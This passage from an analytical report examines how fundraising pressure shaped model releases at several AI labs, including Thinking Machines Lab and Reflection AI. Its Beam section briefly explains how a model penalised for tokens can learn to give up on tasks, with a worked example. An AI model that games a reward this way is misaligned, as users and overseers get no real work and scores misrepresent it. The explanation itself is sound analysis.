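A model release after the Nvidia deal wouldn't show that fundraising had forced SSI to release it either, because SSI had already secured the money and Sutskever had given other reasons for an early release the previous November. A release could help SSI raise its next round, but it could also just mean that the model was ready. Singh's account of SSI in October 2026 still doesn't mention a released model.

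### Why later investors need a larger success

Leonis gives the example of a lab valued at $32 billion, the same as SSI in its 2025 round, that needs another $15 billion and ends up worth $100 billion. The $15 billion is Leonis's assumption, not SSI's estimate. Leonis calculates that an investor who buys in at $32 billion would get a return of about 2.5 times after dilution, but the correct figure depends on the price later investors pay.

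Let V be the valuation at which today's investor buys, N the extra money the lab needs, P the pre-money valuation at which it raises that money, and X its final value. Today's shareholders keep P/(P + N) of the company, so today's investor gets back

R = (X / V) × P / (P + N)

times the original investment. If the price stays at $32 billion, the lab has to sell 32 per cent of itself to raise the $15 billion, and R is 100/47, or about 2.1. For R to reach 2.5, the new investors have to accept only 20 per cent of the company for their $15 billion. That means a pre-money valuation of $60 billion, nearly twice the old one, for a lab that still has nothing to sell.

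The next table shows how the price of that $15 billion divides the same $100 billion outcome between the two groups of investors.

| Pre-money valuation of the new round | Share sold | Today's investor gets back | New investor gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16bn | 48% | 1.6 times | 3.2 times |
| $32bn | 32% | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
| $60bn | 20% | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| $85bn | 15% | 2.7 times | 1.0 times |

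Existing investors gain when new ones pay more, which gives them a reason to talk up the lab between rounds. The higher the valuation at which new investors buy in, the less they gain if the lab succeeds and is worth $100 billion. At $85 billion, they only get their money back. At $60 billion, they would need a 75 per cent chance of success to break even on average, if failure left them with nothing.

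Investors would therefore accept a $60 billion valuation only if they thought the lab could become worth far more than $100 billion. Suppose they want ten times their money from a success, because most labs of this kind will fail. Without later dilution, SSI's first investors needed the company to become worth $50 billion, and its second group needed $320 billion. Investors in the example, where the lab is worth $75 billion after the new cash, would need $750 billion.

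A higher valuation requires later evidence that supports a larger outcome or makes success much more likely. A promising small experiment might justify the $5 billion valuation but not the $75 billion one, even if SSI shows it only to experts in private. Nvidia can accept a smaller success if chip sales cover part of the cost of its investment, but a venture fund that invests beside it can earn a return only from its shares.

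## Thinking Machines Lab: a failed round and the releases that followed

Safe Superintelligence raised its valuation from $5 billion to $32 billion without releasing anything. In late 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, tried to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion, up from $12 billion, but the round never closed. Over the following ten months the lab released two AI models and previewed another, and by November 2026 it was reportedly about to raise $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion.

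Before the round failed, the lab had already planned or started much of the work it later released. The dates therefore only partly support the conclusion that the failed round forced the releases.

### Rounds, releases and departures

| Date | Money | Releases | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Murati and her co-founders start the lab | | |
| July 2025 | Lab confirms $2bn at a $12bn valuation | | |
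| October 2025 | | Tinker, a fine-tuning service | Andrew Tulloch |
| November 2025 | Reports of talks for up to $5bn at $50bn or more | | |
| January 2026 | Round still open after about two months | | Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Sam Schoenholz, Lia Guy, Ian O'Connell |
| March 2026 | Nvidia invests an undisclosed sum | | Joshua Gross |
| May 2026 | | Preview of "interaction models" | 13 of 42 founding staff gone by now |
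| July 2026 | | Inkling, an open-weight model | |
| September 2026 | Reports of talks at $40bn or more | | |
| November 2026 | Reports that a $5bn round is about to close | Inkling 2 Small | |

Reports give the lab's 2025 valuation as either $10 billion or $12 billion because some use the pre-money figure and others the post-money one. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gives the pre-money figure, and Hinchliffe's *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible* (2025) reports that the lab later confirmed the post-money figure. A pre-money valuation of $50 billion would have been about 4.2 times the 2025 post-money valuation.

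Reports of the departures are harder to reconcile. On 14 January 2026, Murati announced that the lab had parted with Zoph, its chief technology officer. OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired him, Metz and Schoenholz. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) lists Zoph and Metz as co-founders and Schoenholz as a member of the larger founding team. Guy and O'Connell left a day later, and Guy also went to OpenAI. Tulloch, another co-founder, had gone to Meta in October, so the lab lost three of its six co-founders in about three months. According to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026), Meta hired Metz in August, but he had left Thinking Machines seven months earlier.

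The two companies disagree about why Zoph left. Murati told staff that she had fired him for "unethical conduct," a person with knowledge of the situation told The Information. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he might leave. She also said that OpenAI didn't share Murati's concerns and that the hiring had been under way for several weeks. If so, Zoph's dismissal doesn't explain why OpenAI was recruiting from the lab.

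### Why the $50 billion round failed

The lab had raised its first $2 billion without revealing what it was building, and the smallest investment it accepted was $50 million, McKay writes in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*. In *OpenAI Transfers Their Drama IP to Thinking Machines Lab*, Siegler cites reports that the lab refused to share much with potential investors and gave Murati unusual control. Siegler is a former partner at GV, a venture firm that owns shares in the lab.

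By November 2025 the lab was seeking up to $5 billion more, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*, which relies on reporting by The Information. It was also working on a consumer product, possibly a voice assistant. In January 2026, *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*, in Alex Heath's newsletter Sources, cited people close to the lab who said it had struggled for a couple of months to raise the money and lacked a clear product or business strategy. They didn't say which documents or results investors had asked for, and neither report quotes an investor who turned the lab down.

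Heath writes that Thinking Machines hadn't been training a foundation model during 2025, when Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all made large gains. Kahn and Goldman found that the lab had given no hint of when it would have a widely available model or start to earn revenue. Investors may have heard more in private, since the press knew about the planned voice assistant, but there was no product yet for them to try.

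Tinker was the one thing available to try. It lets researchers fine-tune an open model (train it further on their own data) without running the computers themselves. According to *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* (Rumage, 2026), Tinker uses low-rank adaptation. This method leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block of about 16.8 million weights, a typical setting would train only about 131,000 added weights. The method makes fine-tuning cheap, and it let the lab sell a service built on other companies' models before it had a model of its own.

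Fortune (2025) called Tinker the lab's first commercial product, although Kahn and Goldman describe the October release as a tightly controlled beta. The failed round therefore involved a lab that had just left the pre-product stage and still had little revenue. Having a product may even have made the pitch harder, because investors could now compare an actual business with the price, whereas in the first round they could imagine almost any business.

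Secrecy alone can't explain the failure, because the lab had been at least as secretive in the first round, and Safe Superintelligence reached a $32 billion valuation while showing the public nothing. The bigger change was the price. Ignoring later dilution, if investors wanted ten times their money from a success, the lab's first backers needed it to become worth $120 billion. New investors putting in $5 billion at a valuation of $50 billion before their investment would have needed it to become worth $550 billion, which the founders' records alone were unlikely to justify.

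The January departures came too late to have caused the original difficulty, but they probably made it worse. Several investors told The Information that the announcement had caught them off guard. Others were "rattled," according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*.

### How a stalled valuation affects staff

Take again the researcher whose 0.1 per cent of the lab is worth $12 million on paper. If new investors accept a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, the stake becomes worth $50 million. While the lab is negotiating, the researcher can think of the stake as worth

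12 + 38p

million dollars, where p is the chance that the round closes. With p at 60 per cent, that is $34.8 million, and the researcher would turn down a rival's $30 million. Now suppose three well-known colleagues leave and each departure cuts p by ten percentage points. The stake is then worth only $23.4 million to the researcher, who takes the offer. That resignation lowers p again for everyone who remains.

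The numbers in this example are invented, and it ignores risk, which makes the problem worse. A researcher can't easily sell shares in a private lab, whereas Google and Meta have offered AI researchers stock that they can turn into cash within months, Kahn and Goldman write. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with the lab's employees told Kahn and Goldman that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise." The researcher also speculated that Simo had seen a chance to damage the lab's fundraising by hiring its prominent staff. Whatever her motives, such a hire could help a competitor both by adding a researcher and by making it harder for the lab to raise money.

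A release can help with both problems. It gives investors something to test, which may raise p, and it gives recruits a reason to believe that the lab will finish what it starts. In January, Siegler guessed that the lab might soon announce new funding to counter the story of its departures, mainly to help with recruiting.

But a successful release also draws competitors' attention to the people who made it. Joshua Gross, a founding engineer who built Tinker, joined Meta in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). He was the fifth founding member Meta had hired. Meta had reportedly offered about $1 billion for the whole company, and when Murati refused, it recruited people one at a time. Albergotti thought Amazon could have done the same to Adept. Hiring a lab's staff this way returns no money to its investors.

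The stalled round doesn't explain all the departures. Tulloch left in October, three months after the lab confirmed a record first round and before the press reported any trouble with the next one. Meta is reportedly paying him $1.5 billion over six years, according to The Next Web. A stake worth that much would be 3 per cent of the lab at a $50 billion valuation, so even a successful round might not have kept him.

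The lab also kept hiring after the round failed. By May 2026 its staff had more than quadrupled since launch, to over 150, even though 13 of the 42 founding members had left, according to a Business Insider count that The American Bazaar repeats. By July it had about 200 people. The lab struggled to keep its most sought-after researchers, but many others still wanted to join.

### Whether the failed round caused the releases

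Tinker came out before the round had failed, so the failure can't have caused the release, but the lab could still have wanted a product in time for the pitch. *The $2B Mira Murati Mystery* (2026), an article from Puck, quotes a person close to the company who said Tinker seemed designed merely to "remind people" that the company existed. This is one anonymous person's impression and doesn't describe how the lab decided to build Tinker.

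Murati had worried about the lack of a product even earlier. In summer 2025, after several of her researchers had turned down offers from Meta, she told staff in a message that the good publicity was a distraction because the lab hadn't built anything yet. Two people who saw the message described it to reporter Stephanie Palazzolo. The lab had just raised $2 billion, so it wasn't short of money. Murati may already have been thinking about the next round, or she may simply have wanted her staff to get on with the work.

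Thinking Machines Lab previewed its interaction models, which a user can interrupt or show things to while they respond, in May 2026, four months after the round had stalled. The timing is consistent with the lab needing something to show, but the project also resembles the voice assistant it was already working on in November. Several people told Puck that the preview was underwhelming for a lab with so much money, and one person familiar with the company said nobody in this field gets to work in secret for three years. These comments are good evidence that outsiders expected results, but they don't show that those expectations determined the release date.

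Inkling is the most important case, but it is unclear when work on it began. The lab developed it from scratch in less than nine months, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Лабораторія Міри Мураті Thinking Machines представила відкриту модель AI*. Inkling was released on 15 July 2026, so this would put the start after mid-October 2025, around the time the lab was preparing to raise money. Telegrafi's *Thinking Machines prezanton Inkling, një model gjigant i hapur* seems to give nine months as the time the lab took to ship something and earn revenue. The failed round probably didn't give the lab the idea of releasing its own models, because The Decoder's report on the January departures already mentions that it planned to do so in 2026.

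The main evidence on the other side is Heath's statement that the lab hadn't been training a foundation model. Both accounts could be right if the lab spent the autumn preparing data and testing small versions, then started the main training run in 2026. In that case, the failed round could have made the lab start the run sooner, choose a larger model or release it earlier than planned.

The lab took one shortcut by using Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate some of Inkling's training data, a practice Telegrafi calls distillation. A lab might do this because it is in a hurry or because it wants to save money. The lab says it will train its next model entirely by itself.

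Inkling seems meant to do more than impress investors. For that alone, the lab could have shown them its good results privately without releasing the weights. Instead, anyone can download the model and run their own tests. It has 975 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses 41 billion of them at a time. The lab admits in its announcement that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today," as The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model* reports. Artificial Analysis gave it 41 points on its general index, the best score for an open-weight model from a US lab, but also found a hallucination rate of 63 per cent.

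Thinking Machines Lab chose some of its evidence more favourably. The lab and the hedge fund Bridgewater used Tinker to train an open model on Bridgewater's financial knowledge. They reported that the model scored 84.7 per cent on tests of financial reasoning, outperforming leading proprietary models at a much lower cost. Telegrafi notes that the two companies ran this evaluation themselves.

The timing of Nvidia's investment also weakens the claim that the lab had to release a model before anyone would invest. In March 2026, four months before Inkling came out, Nvidia made what both companies called a "significant investment." The lab agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems starting in 2027, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup*. But Nvidia had already invested in the first round, could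 have seen private results, and stood to sell many chips.

The investment may have helped produce the release. Telegrafi links the Nvidia systems on which Inkling ran to the March agreement. If the lab got some of that computing capacity early, the investment made the model possible. But the plan also increased how much money the lab would later need. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $50–60 billion to build. The lab could rent the capacity, but its first $2 billion would still cover only a small part of the cost.

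The lab's internal records could settle much of this. If its November 2025 slides for investors included a promise to release a model by the following summer, the wish to raise money had shaped its plans before the round failed. Training logs would show when Inkling's main run began. If board minutes or project schedules from January to March 2026 show that the stalled round led the lab to move researchers and computers from other work to Inkling, or to bring the release forward, then the failure itself changed its plans. Investors who declined could say what they had asked to see, and the Nvidia contract would show whether any payment depended on a release. Comparable documents from OpenAI became public only because Musk sued it.

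### The $40 billion round

In September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* cited one person who said the lab wanted at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, with Accel, an existing investor, in talks to lead. Two days after the first reports, Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026) repeated a larger figure of $5 billion to $6 billion from The Information, with Nvidia providing about half.

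The lab did announce a new model, but reports that it announced a $5 billion round at the same time, on 5 November, are poorly supported. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* quotes at length from the company's blog post about the model but mentions no funding beyond the 2025 round. The claim of a funding announcement appears in DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, which carries a notice that an AI model generated the text. Even that article says only that the lab had started raising the money.

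A better account comes from Business Insider, as retold on 9 November by *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). It says Accel is leading a $5 billion round at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion, and the lab expects to close it in November. Both companies declined to comment, which would be odd if the lab had announced the deal four days earlier. The round hadn't closed by 9 November, and the terms came from people who weren't speaking for the lab. On those terms the new investors would own a ninth of the company. If Nvidia still provides half the money, as was reportedly the plan in September, about $2.5 billion would come from investors that don't sell chips.

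Inkling 2 Small probably did little to set the price, because the valuation was already about $40 billion in early September. The release could still have reassured investors who were about to sign. Even if the lab was rushing to impress them, it first offered the model only through Tinker and held back the weights for about a week so that outsiders could finish testing the model's safety.

Investors would also have needed an explanation of the benchmark score. The lab said that Inkling 2 Small "far surpasses" its earlier models with 31 points on the Artificial Analysis index, although Inkling had scored 41 in July. The claim and both scores can be true only if Artificial Analysis changed how it calculates the index. An investor who compared the two announcements without knowing this would have concluded that the new model was worse.

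The expected price is $10 billion lower than what the lab wanted a year earlier, when it had no model of its own and little revenue. We can't tell from this how much the releases were worth to investors, because we don't know what investors would have paid in January. If their best offer then was $15 billion, the releases may have added a great deal.

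## Reflection AI: computing contracts larger than its disclosed funding

Thinking Machines Lab planned to use far more computing than its first $2 billion could buy. Reflection AI, which former DeepMind researchers Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded in 2024, has done the same. Under its largest computing contract, it agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month until the end of 2029, for a total of about $6.3 billion. That is roughly three times its confirmed funding of $2.13 billion, which it raised in two rounds in 2025.

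### From $545 million to $25 billion

| Date | Money | Valuation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $130m | $545m | Raised, according to the data company PitchBook |
| September 2025 | about $1bn | $4.5–5.5bn, including the new money | Talks, according to unnamed sources |
| October 2025 | $2bn | $8bn | Raised, according to Reflection |
| March 2026 | $2.5bn | $25bn pre-money | Talks, according to unnamed sources |

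Figures in Reuters' *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI raises $2 billion in funding* show that the October 2025 valuation was nearly 15 times the one from March. Part of the increase was the new cash. DealStreetAsia's *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes up to $5.5b valuation* describes talks a month earlier that valued the lab at no more than about $4.5 billion before the investment. If the $8 billion October valuation includes the $2 billion raised, the pre-investment valuation had risen to $6 billion.

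Reflection also changed its plan between the two rounds. It started with tools that automate software development, which a company can build on another lab's model. By October it was promising investors an open-weight frontier model in 2026, which required a large cluster of its own. The second round raised much more money at a higher valuation, but the new plan would also spend money much faster.

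In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Reflection was in talks to raise $2.5 billion at a $25 billion valuation (Khanna, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes $25 billion valuation, WSJ reports*). The lab had earlier hoped for a valuation above $20 billion (Poddar, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes $25B in massive funding showdown*). In April, Laskin told CNBC that he was raising money at the $25 billion valuation.

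Reports disagree about whether this round closed. Güldağ's *Nvidia, Reflection AI’ı satın almak için masaya oturdu* says Reflection reached the $25 billion valuation in March. Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) says the lab has raised a total of about $4.7 billion, close to the sum of the earlier rounds and a completed $2.5 billion round. But Bloomberg's *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) still mentioned only talks in October. The round may have closed quietly, or some reports may have counted money that investors had only discussed.

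### What the contracts commit it to

Reflection announced the SpaceX terms on 22 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026). The lab rents Nvidia's GB300 chips in SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, with monthly payments starting on 1 July. The rental costs $1.8 billion a year, almost as much as the lab raised in its 2025 round. A second contract, with the cloud company Nebius, is worth more than $1 billion. The two contracts total over $7 billion, which is more than three times Reflection's confirmed funding and well above its total funding even if the $2.5 billion round closed.

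Reflection can leave its SpaceX contract long before it has paid the full amount. *AI startup Reflection signs computing power deal with SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters article, repeats a CNBC report that either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Reflection could therefore have given notice at the start of October and stopped paying around the end of December, so its minimum bill was about $900 million, or 42 per cent of its confirmed funding. From October on, it is committed to only about three months of payments at a time, or $450 million. Reports of the Nebius contract mention no similar right, so Reflection may find that smaller bill harder to get out of.

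SpaceX can end the contract on the same terms. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) points out that Reflection's competitors get computing from the same supplier, and one of them could offer more for the chips. Three months' notice would be enough time to finish a short training run but not a multi-year research programme. An investor in Reflection's next round can't count on the lab having those computers until 2029, even though the contract runs until then.

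### How a monthly bill sets a deadline

Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month even if the chips sit idle, whereas a lab that rents computers by the hour can stop renting when an experiment fails and its researchers need time to think. If a setback delays Reflection's next model by four months, the delay costs $600 million in computing alone. To raise that sum, Reflection would have to sell 2.3 per cent of the company at a pre-money valuation of $25 billion, or 7 per cent at $8 billion.

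The right to cancel helps only if the lab uses it early enough. Suppose Reflection spends another $50 million a month on staff, Nebius and everything else, and wants to keep six months of those costs in reserve after it stops paying SpaceX. The three-month notice period would cost $600 million and the reserve $300 million, so Reflection must give notice while it still has $900 million. The lab hasn't published its cash balance, so the table uses three guesses.

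| Cash on 1 July 2026 | If Reflection keeps the contract, money runs out | Last date to give notice |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5bn (part of the confirmed funding already spent) | Mid-February 2027 | Start of October 2026 |
| $2.13bn (all of the confirmed funding unspent) | Late May 2027 | Early January 2027 |
| $4.0bn ($1.5bn left and the $2.5bn round closed) | Start of March 2028 | Mid-October 2027 |

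In the first row, Reflection has to decide whether to cancel four and a half months before its money would run out. By then it needs results to show and an answer from new investors. The cancellation clause limits what the lab can lose but also brings the deadline forward. Giving notice would also make it harder to raise money, because the lab would be about to lose most of its computers.

In the third row, the deadline is a year later and October 2026 has no special importance. The pressure that the SpaceX contract put on Reflection that autumn therefore depends largely on the answer to the unanswered question about the $2.5 billion round.

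A fixed bill can also be good for research, because once a lab has paid for the chips, researchers can run unusual experiments at no extra cost and without having to justify each one. But the training run for the next release needs the same chips, and a lab that has to raise money soon has good reason to put the release first. Mynavi News reported that Reflection was already training Beam's successor when it announced Beam.

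### Beam and the model it chose to compete with

Reflection unveiled Beam, its first model, on 5 October 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Reflection said Beam performed about as well on advanced reasoning tests as GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, while using a quarter to a third of the computing. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) shows that Beam compared less favourably on two tests of practical work, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and DeepSWE (coding).

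| Test | Beam | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.1 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 44.4 | 44.0 | not given | 74.2 |

The comparison with GLM-5.2 was flattering. A LessWrong post from June, *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, had ranked it first, but newer open models quickly overtake older ones. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, and in August the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that a Qwen model with only 27 billion had come within one point of it on the Artificial Analysis index.

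Reflection estimated the computing each model uses as twice its number of active parameters times the average number of tokens it writes. CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models* reports that GLM-5.2 has about 40 billion active parameters, or 1.7 times as many as Beam. For GLM-5.2 to need three to four times as much computing as Beam, it must also write 1.7 to 2.3 times as many tokens. The formula leaves out reading the prompt and running the servers, and Help Net Security advises treating the result as a rough guide.

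Beam writes less because Reflection penalised unnecessary tokens during reinforcement learning. Antonoglou told Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that a model trained this way carelessly will learn not to solve the task at all. Suppose a model gains one point for solving a task and loses 0.01 points for every thousand tokens it uses. If an attempt takes 30,000 tokens, the deduction is 0.3 points, so a model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time scores higher by giving up. If more training raises its success rate to 80 per cent, it gains half a point on average by trying. Antonoglou said Reflection avoided the problem with a very large amount of training.

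He also said Beam compared well with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But Marshall found that Reflection had left DeepSeek out of its chart of scores against tokens, though the chart included GLM-5.2, Inkling and several others. Reflection also hadn't yet set a price for its service, so customers couldn't check the claim of lower costs against a price list.

Reflection kept its promise to release the weights that month. Deutscher's (2026) *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* reports that the company published them on 16 October under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, with smaller versions of the model and code for customising it. Reflection had also promised a technical report containing its safety results, and FutureSearch's *Will a Reflection AI open-weight model rank as the #1 open-weights model* cites a technical report on Reflection's website.

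Independent results support Beam's claimed efficiency better than the impression that it was close to the leading models. Artificial Analysis said early signs suggested that Beam would be among the most token-efficient open models for its level of intelligence. But that level seems low. The FutureSearch page, an automatically written forecast from mid-November, puts Beam at about 17.7 points on the new scale of Artificial Analysis's index, against 46.5 for the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 30.6 for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small.

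These figures are second-hand, and they don't disprove Reflection's claim to have matched GLM-5.2 without that model's score on the new scale. But they suggest the launch announcement made Beam look closer to the best open models than it was. Outsiders could correct that impression within weeks because Reflection released the weights.

Training Beam probably used little of Reflection's contracted computing. The main reinforcement-learning run took four weeks on about 10,500 GB300 chips, or roughly 7.1 million chip-hours. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the run would cost $28 million, less than six days of the SpaceX bill. The contracts make sense only if Reflection trains much larger models or runs many more experiments, so its next investors will probably judge it mainly on Beam's successor.

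Reflection says Beam's scores were still rising when the run ended, which suggests that more computing would produce a better model. That helps the lab justify its large computing bill. The claim may be true, but outsiders can't check it because they can't repeat a run of that size.

### The talks with Nvidia

On 10 October, five days after Reflection unveiled Beam, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in the lab or buy it. Nvidia had already invested $800 million, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to deepen investment in or acquire AI startup Reflection* (2026). Nvidia was also considering hiring Reflection's staff and licensing its technology, as Amazon had done with Adept. Bloomberg's source, quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia discusses boosting Reflection investment, computing deal*, said the talks were early and might instead lead to Nvidia providing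 computing power.

Any of these deals could ease the pressure from the SpaceX bill. New equity would help pay it, chips from Nvidia could replace some of the rented ones, and if Nvidia bought the whole company, it would take over the contracts. But SpaceX already has the chips that Reflection rents, so cash Nvidia invested in Reflection would go largely to SpaceX. Nvidia would probably get less of its money back through chip sales than it can expect to from Safe Superintelligence.

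The timing doesn't show that Nvidia negotiated because of Beam. The talks became public six days before Reflection released the weights, so outside tests of the released model didn't prompt them. As a large shareholder, Nvidia may have seen Beam much earlier, or it may have been more interested in the researchers.

Reflection's bill is public, so Nvidia knows that every month of negotiation costs Reflection another $150 million. That could also weaken Reflection's position in the talks, and it would be under the most pressure to accept an offer near its last date for giving notice.

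The outcome was still unclear at the start of December. The FutureSearch forecast cites a report that Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy Reflection. Two weeks later, Mark (2026), in *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal*, still called the talks early-stage. But he relied on the Financial Times and Bloomberg reporting, so his article is weak evidence that nothing had changed.

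Nvidia had reasons to hesitate over a full purchase. The US Justice Department was asking about its acquisitions and investments, two people told Reuters in a report NDTV published as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Hiring the team could avoid a long review, according to the Financial Times. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Down 40% From October Peak Amid China Spying Crisis* reports that in November Nvidia was also looking for a new chief executive and its shares had fallen 40 per cent from their October peak. Nvidia was nonetheless still negotiating to buy another AI company, Inception, according to the same article.

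### Other reasons to release a model in October

Reflection took on customers before it had released any model, so it would have needed to finish one even if it never raised money again. In May 2026 Axios reported that the lab would supply models for the Genesis Mission, a US Energy Department programme at the national laboratories, and that it had signed an agreement with the Pentagon for use in classified settings, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia reportedly in talks over Reflection AI tie-up*. Reflection was also part of a deal, brokered by the US government, to build AI for South Korea.

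These customers want models they can run and change themselves. Laskin made the same argument at the launch: "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). The Trump administration wants American companies to provide such models so that other countries don't rely on Chinese ones. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in 1789 Capital, which has invested in Reflection.

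Competition gave the lab another reason to hurry. About two months after GLM-5.2 became the best open model, a much smaller model could nearly match it, and Beam would have looked worse with every month of delay. American rivals were releasing open models too. Thinking Machines had published Inkling in July, and Meta released the larger Muse Spark Open on 15 October, the day before Beam's weights came out. Reflection got attention before Meta did by announcing Beam on 5 October, while it was still testing the model.

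These reasons are hard to separate from fundraising because investors value Reflection partly for the demand for American open models. A missed government deadline or a better model from Meta would also have hurt its next funding round.

The SpaceX bill can't be the reason Reflection aimed for 2026, because the lab made that promise about eight months before it signed the contract. The bill could still have influenced its decision to release a modest model in October instead of waiting for the successor. FutureSearch, citing the technical report, says Reflection presented Beam as a quick preview trained in under four weeks. Deutscher gives two months, and the shorter figure may cover only one stage of training. By either figure, Beam was a small project for a lab with so much computing under contract.

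If the $2.5 billion round was still open, a quick preview gave Reflection something to show investors while it paid SpaceX $150 million a month. If the round had closed by the summer, Reflection probably had more than a year before it needed new money, and its customers and competitors explain the October release better than the SpaceX bill does.

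## Flapping Airplanes and Discovery Loop: a billion dollars before a product

Reflection AI had a model to show when it was negotiating with Nvidia in October 2026. That month Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab with no product for sale, raised $1 billion. Discovery Loop, Jeff Dean's new lab, closed a larger round six weeks later. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs had raised about $1 billion in March.

| Lab | Date | Money raised | Valuation |
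|---|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | January 2026 | $180m | $1.5bn |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | about $1bn | $3.5bn |
| Flapping Airplanes | October 2026 | $1bn | $6bn |
| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2bn | Not disclosed |

The $6 billion figure in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) comes from a Bloomberg report. All three labs asked their investors to wait. AMI's chief executive said it would run much like a research lab and move to products later. According to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), Flapping Airplanes was two months old and had 11 people when it postponed seeking customers and revenue, because it thought commercial pressure would take energy away from its main research problem.

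### Learning from less data

That problem is how to train a model on far less data. The lab estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. To close the gap, the lab may even replace gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in many small steps that reduce its error.

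A lab with this aim might seem to need less money than its rivals, but data is only part of the cost. The computing needed to train a model is roughly

C = 6 × N × D × k

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and k is how many times training goes through that data. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, trained once on 10 trillion tokens. Suppose a new method needs only a thousandth of the text but has to go through it 50 times, with a model ten times as large. The computing bill then falls by only half, and the finished model costs about ten times as much to run.

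Those numbers are invented, but the lab's co-founder Aidan Smith suspects something similar. He told TBPN's interviewers that data-efficient models might not be cheaper to run and could be larger, and he cited the human brain as a precedent. This is hard to reconcile with the company's goal, as reported in UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*, of making models that are cheaper both to train and to use.

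The search for a method can be cheap. Experiments on learning from little data use small datasets, so Flapping Airplanes can try many ideas on a modest number of chips. But if one of them works, the lab would probably want ten times more computing, as Safe Superintelligence did as soon as it thought its research was worth scaling up.

The venture firm Sequoia has backed Flapping Airplanes since January. David Cahn, a partner there, favours research projects that may take five to ten years. The $1.18 billion the lab has raised would last ten years at $118 million a year. If spending started at $100 million a year and doubled annually, the money would last 3.2 years. The research aim therefore reduces the lab's need to raise more money only if that aim also keeps spending from growing.

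### What the lab had to show by October

The best public evidence of Ben Spector's technical work predates the company. At Stanford he worked on how graphics chips run language models. For each pass through a model, a chip usually runs a series of about a hundred small programs called kernels. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025) explains that the chip does no useful work while each kernel starts and finishes. The Stanford researchers merged all the kernels into one "megakernel."

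Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) then tried the idea on a model with 70 billion parameters in *We Bought the Whole GPU*. They processed 65,536 prompts with over 22 per cent more throughput than SGLang, an existing system for running models, so a job that takes 100 hours on SGLang would take about 82. They also released the code, so outsiders with the right chips could repeat the test.

Flapping Airplanes has since built a larger megakernel framework. Its founders say it can train a model, run a model and play a video game at the same time in one program on the chip, according to UA.News. 24-ore's *Laboratori njëvjeçar i inteligjencës artificiale Flapping Airplanes mbledh 1 miliard dollarë* reports that they also consider it the most complete framework of its kind in the world. Generating text keeps a chip's memory busy, while training mostly uses its arithmetic units, so doing both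 at once should leave less of the chip idle.

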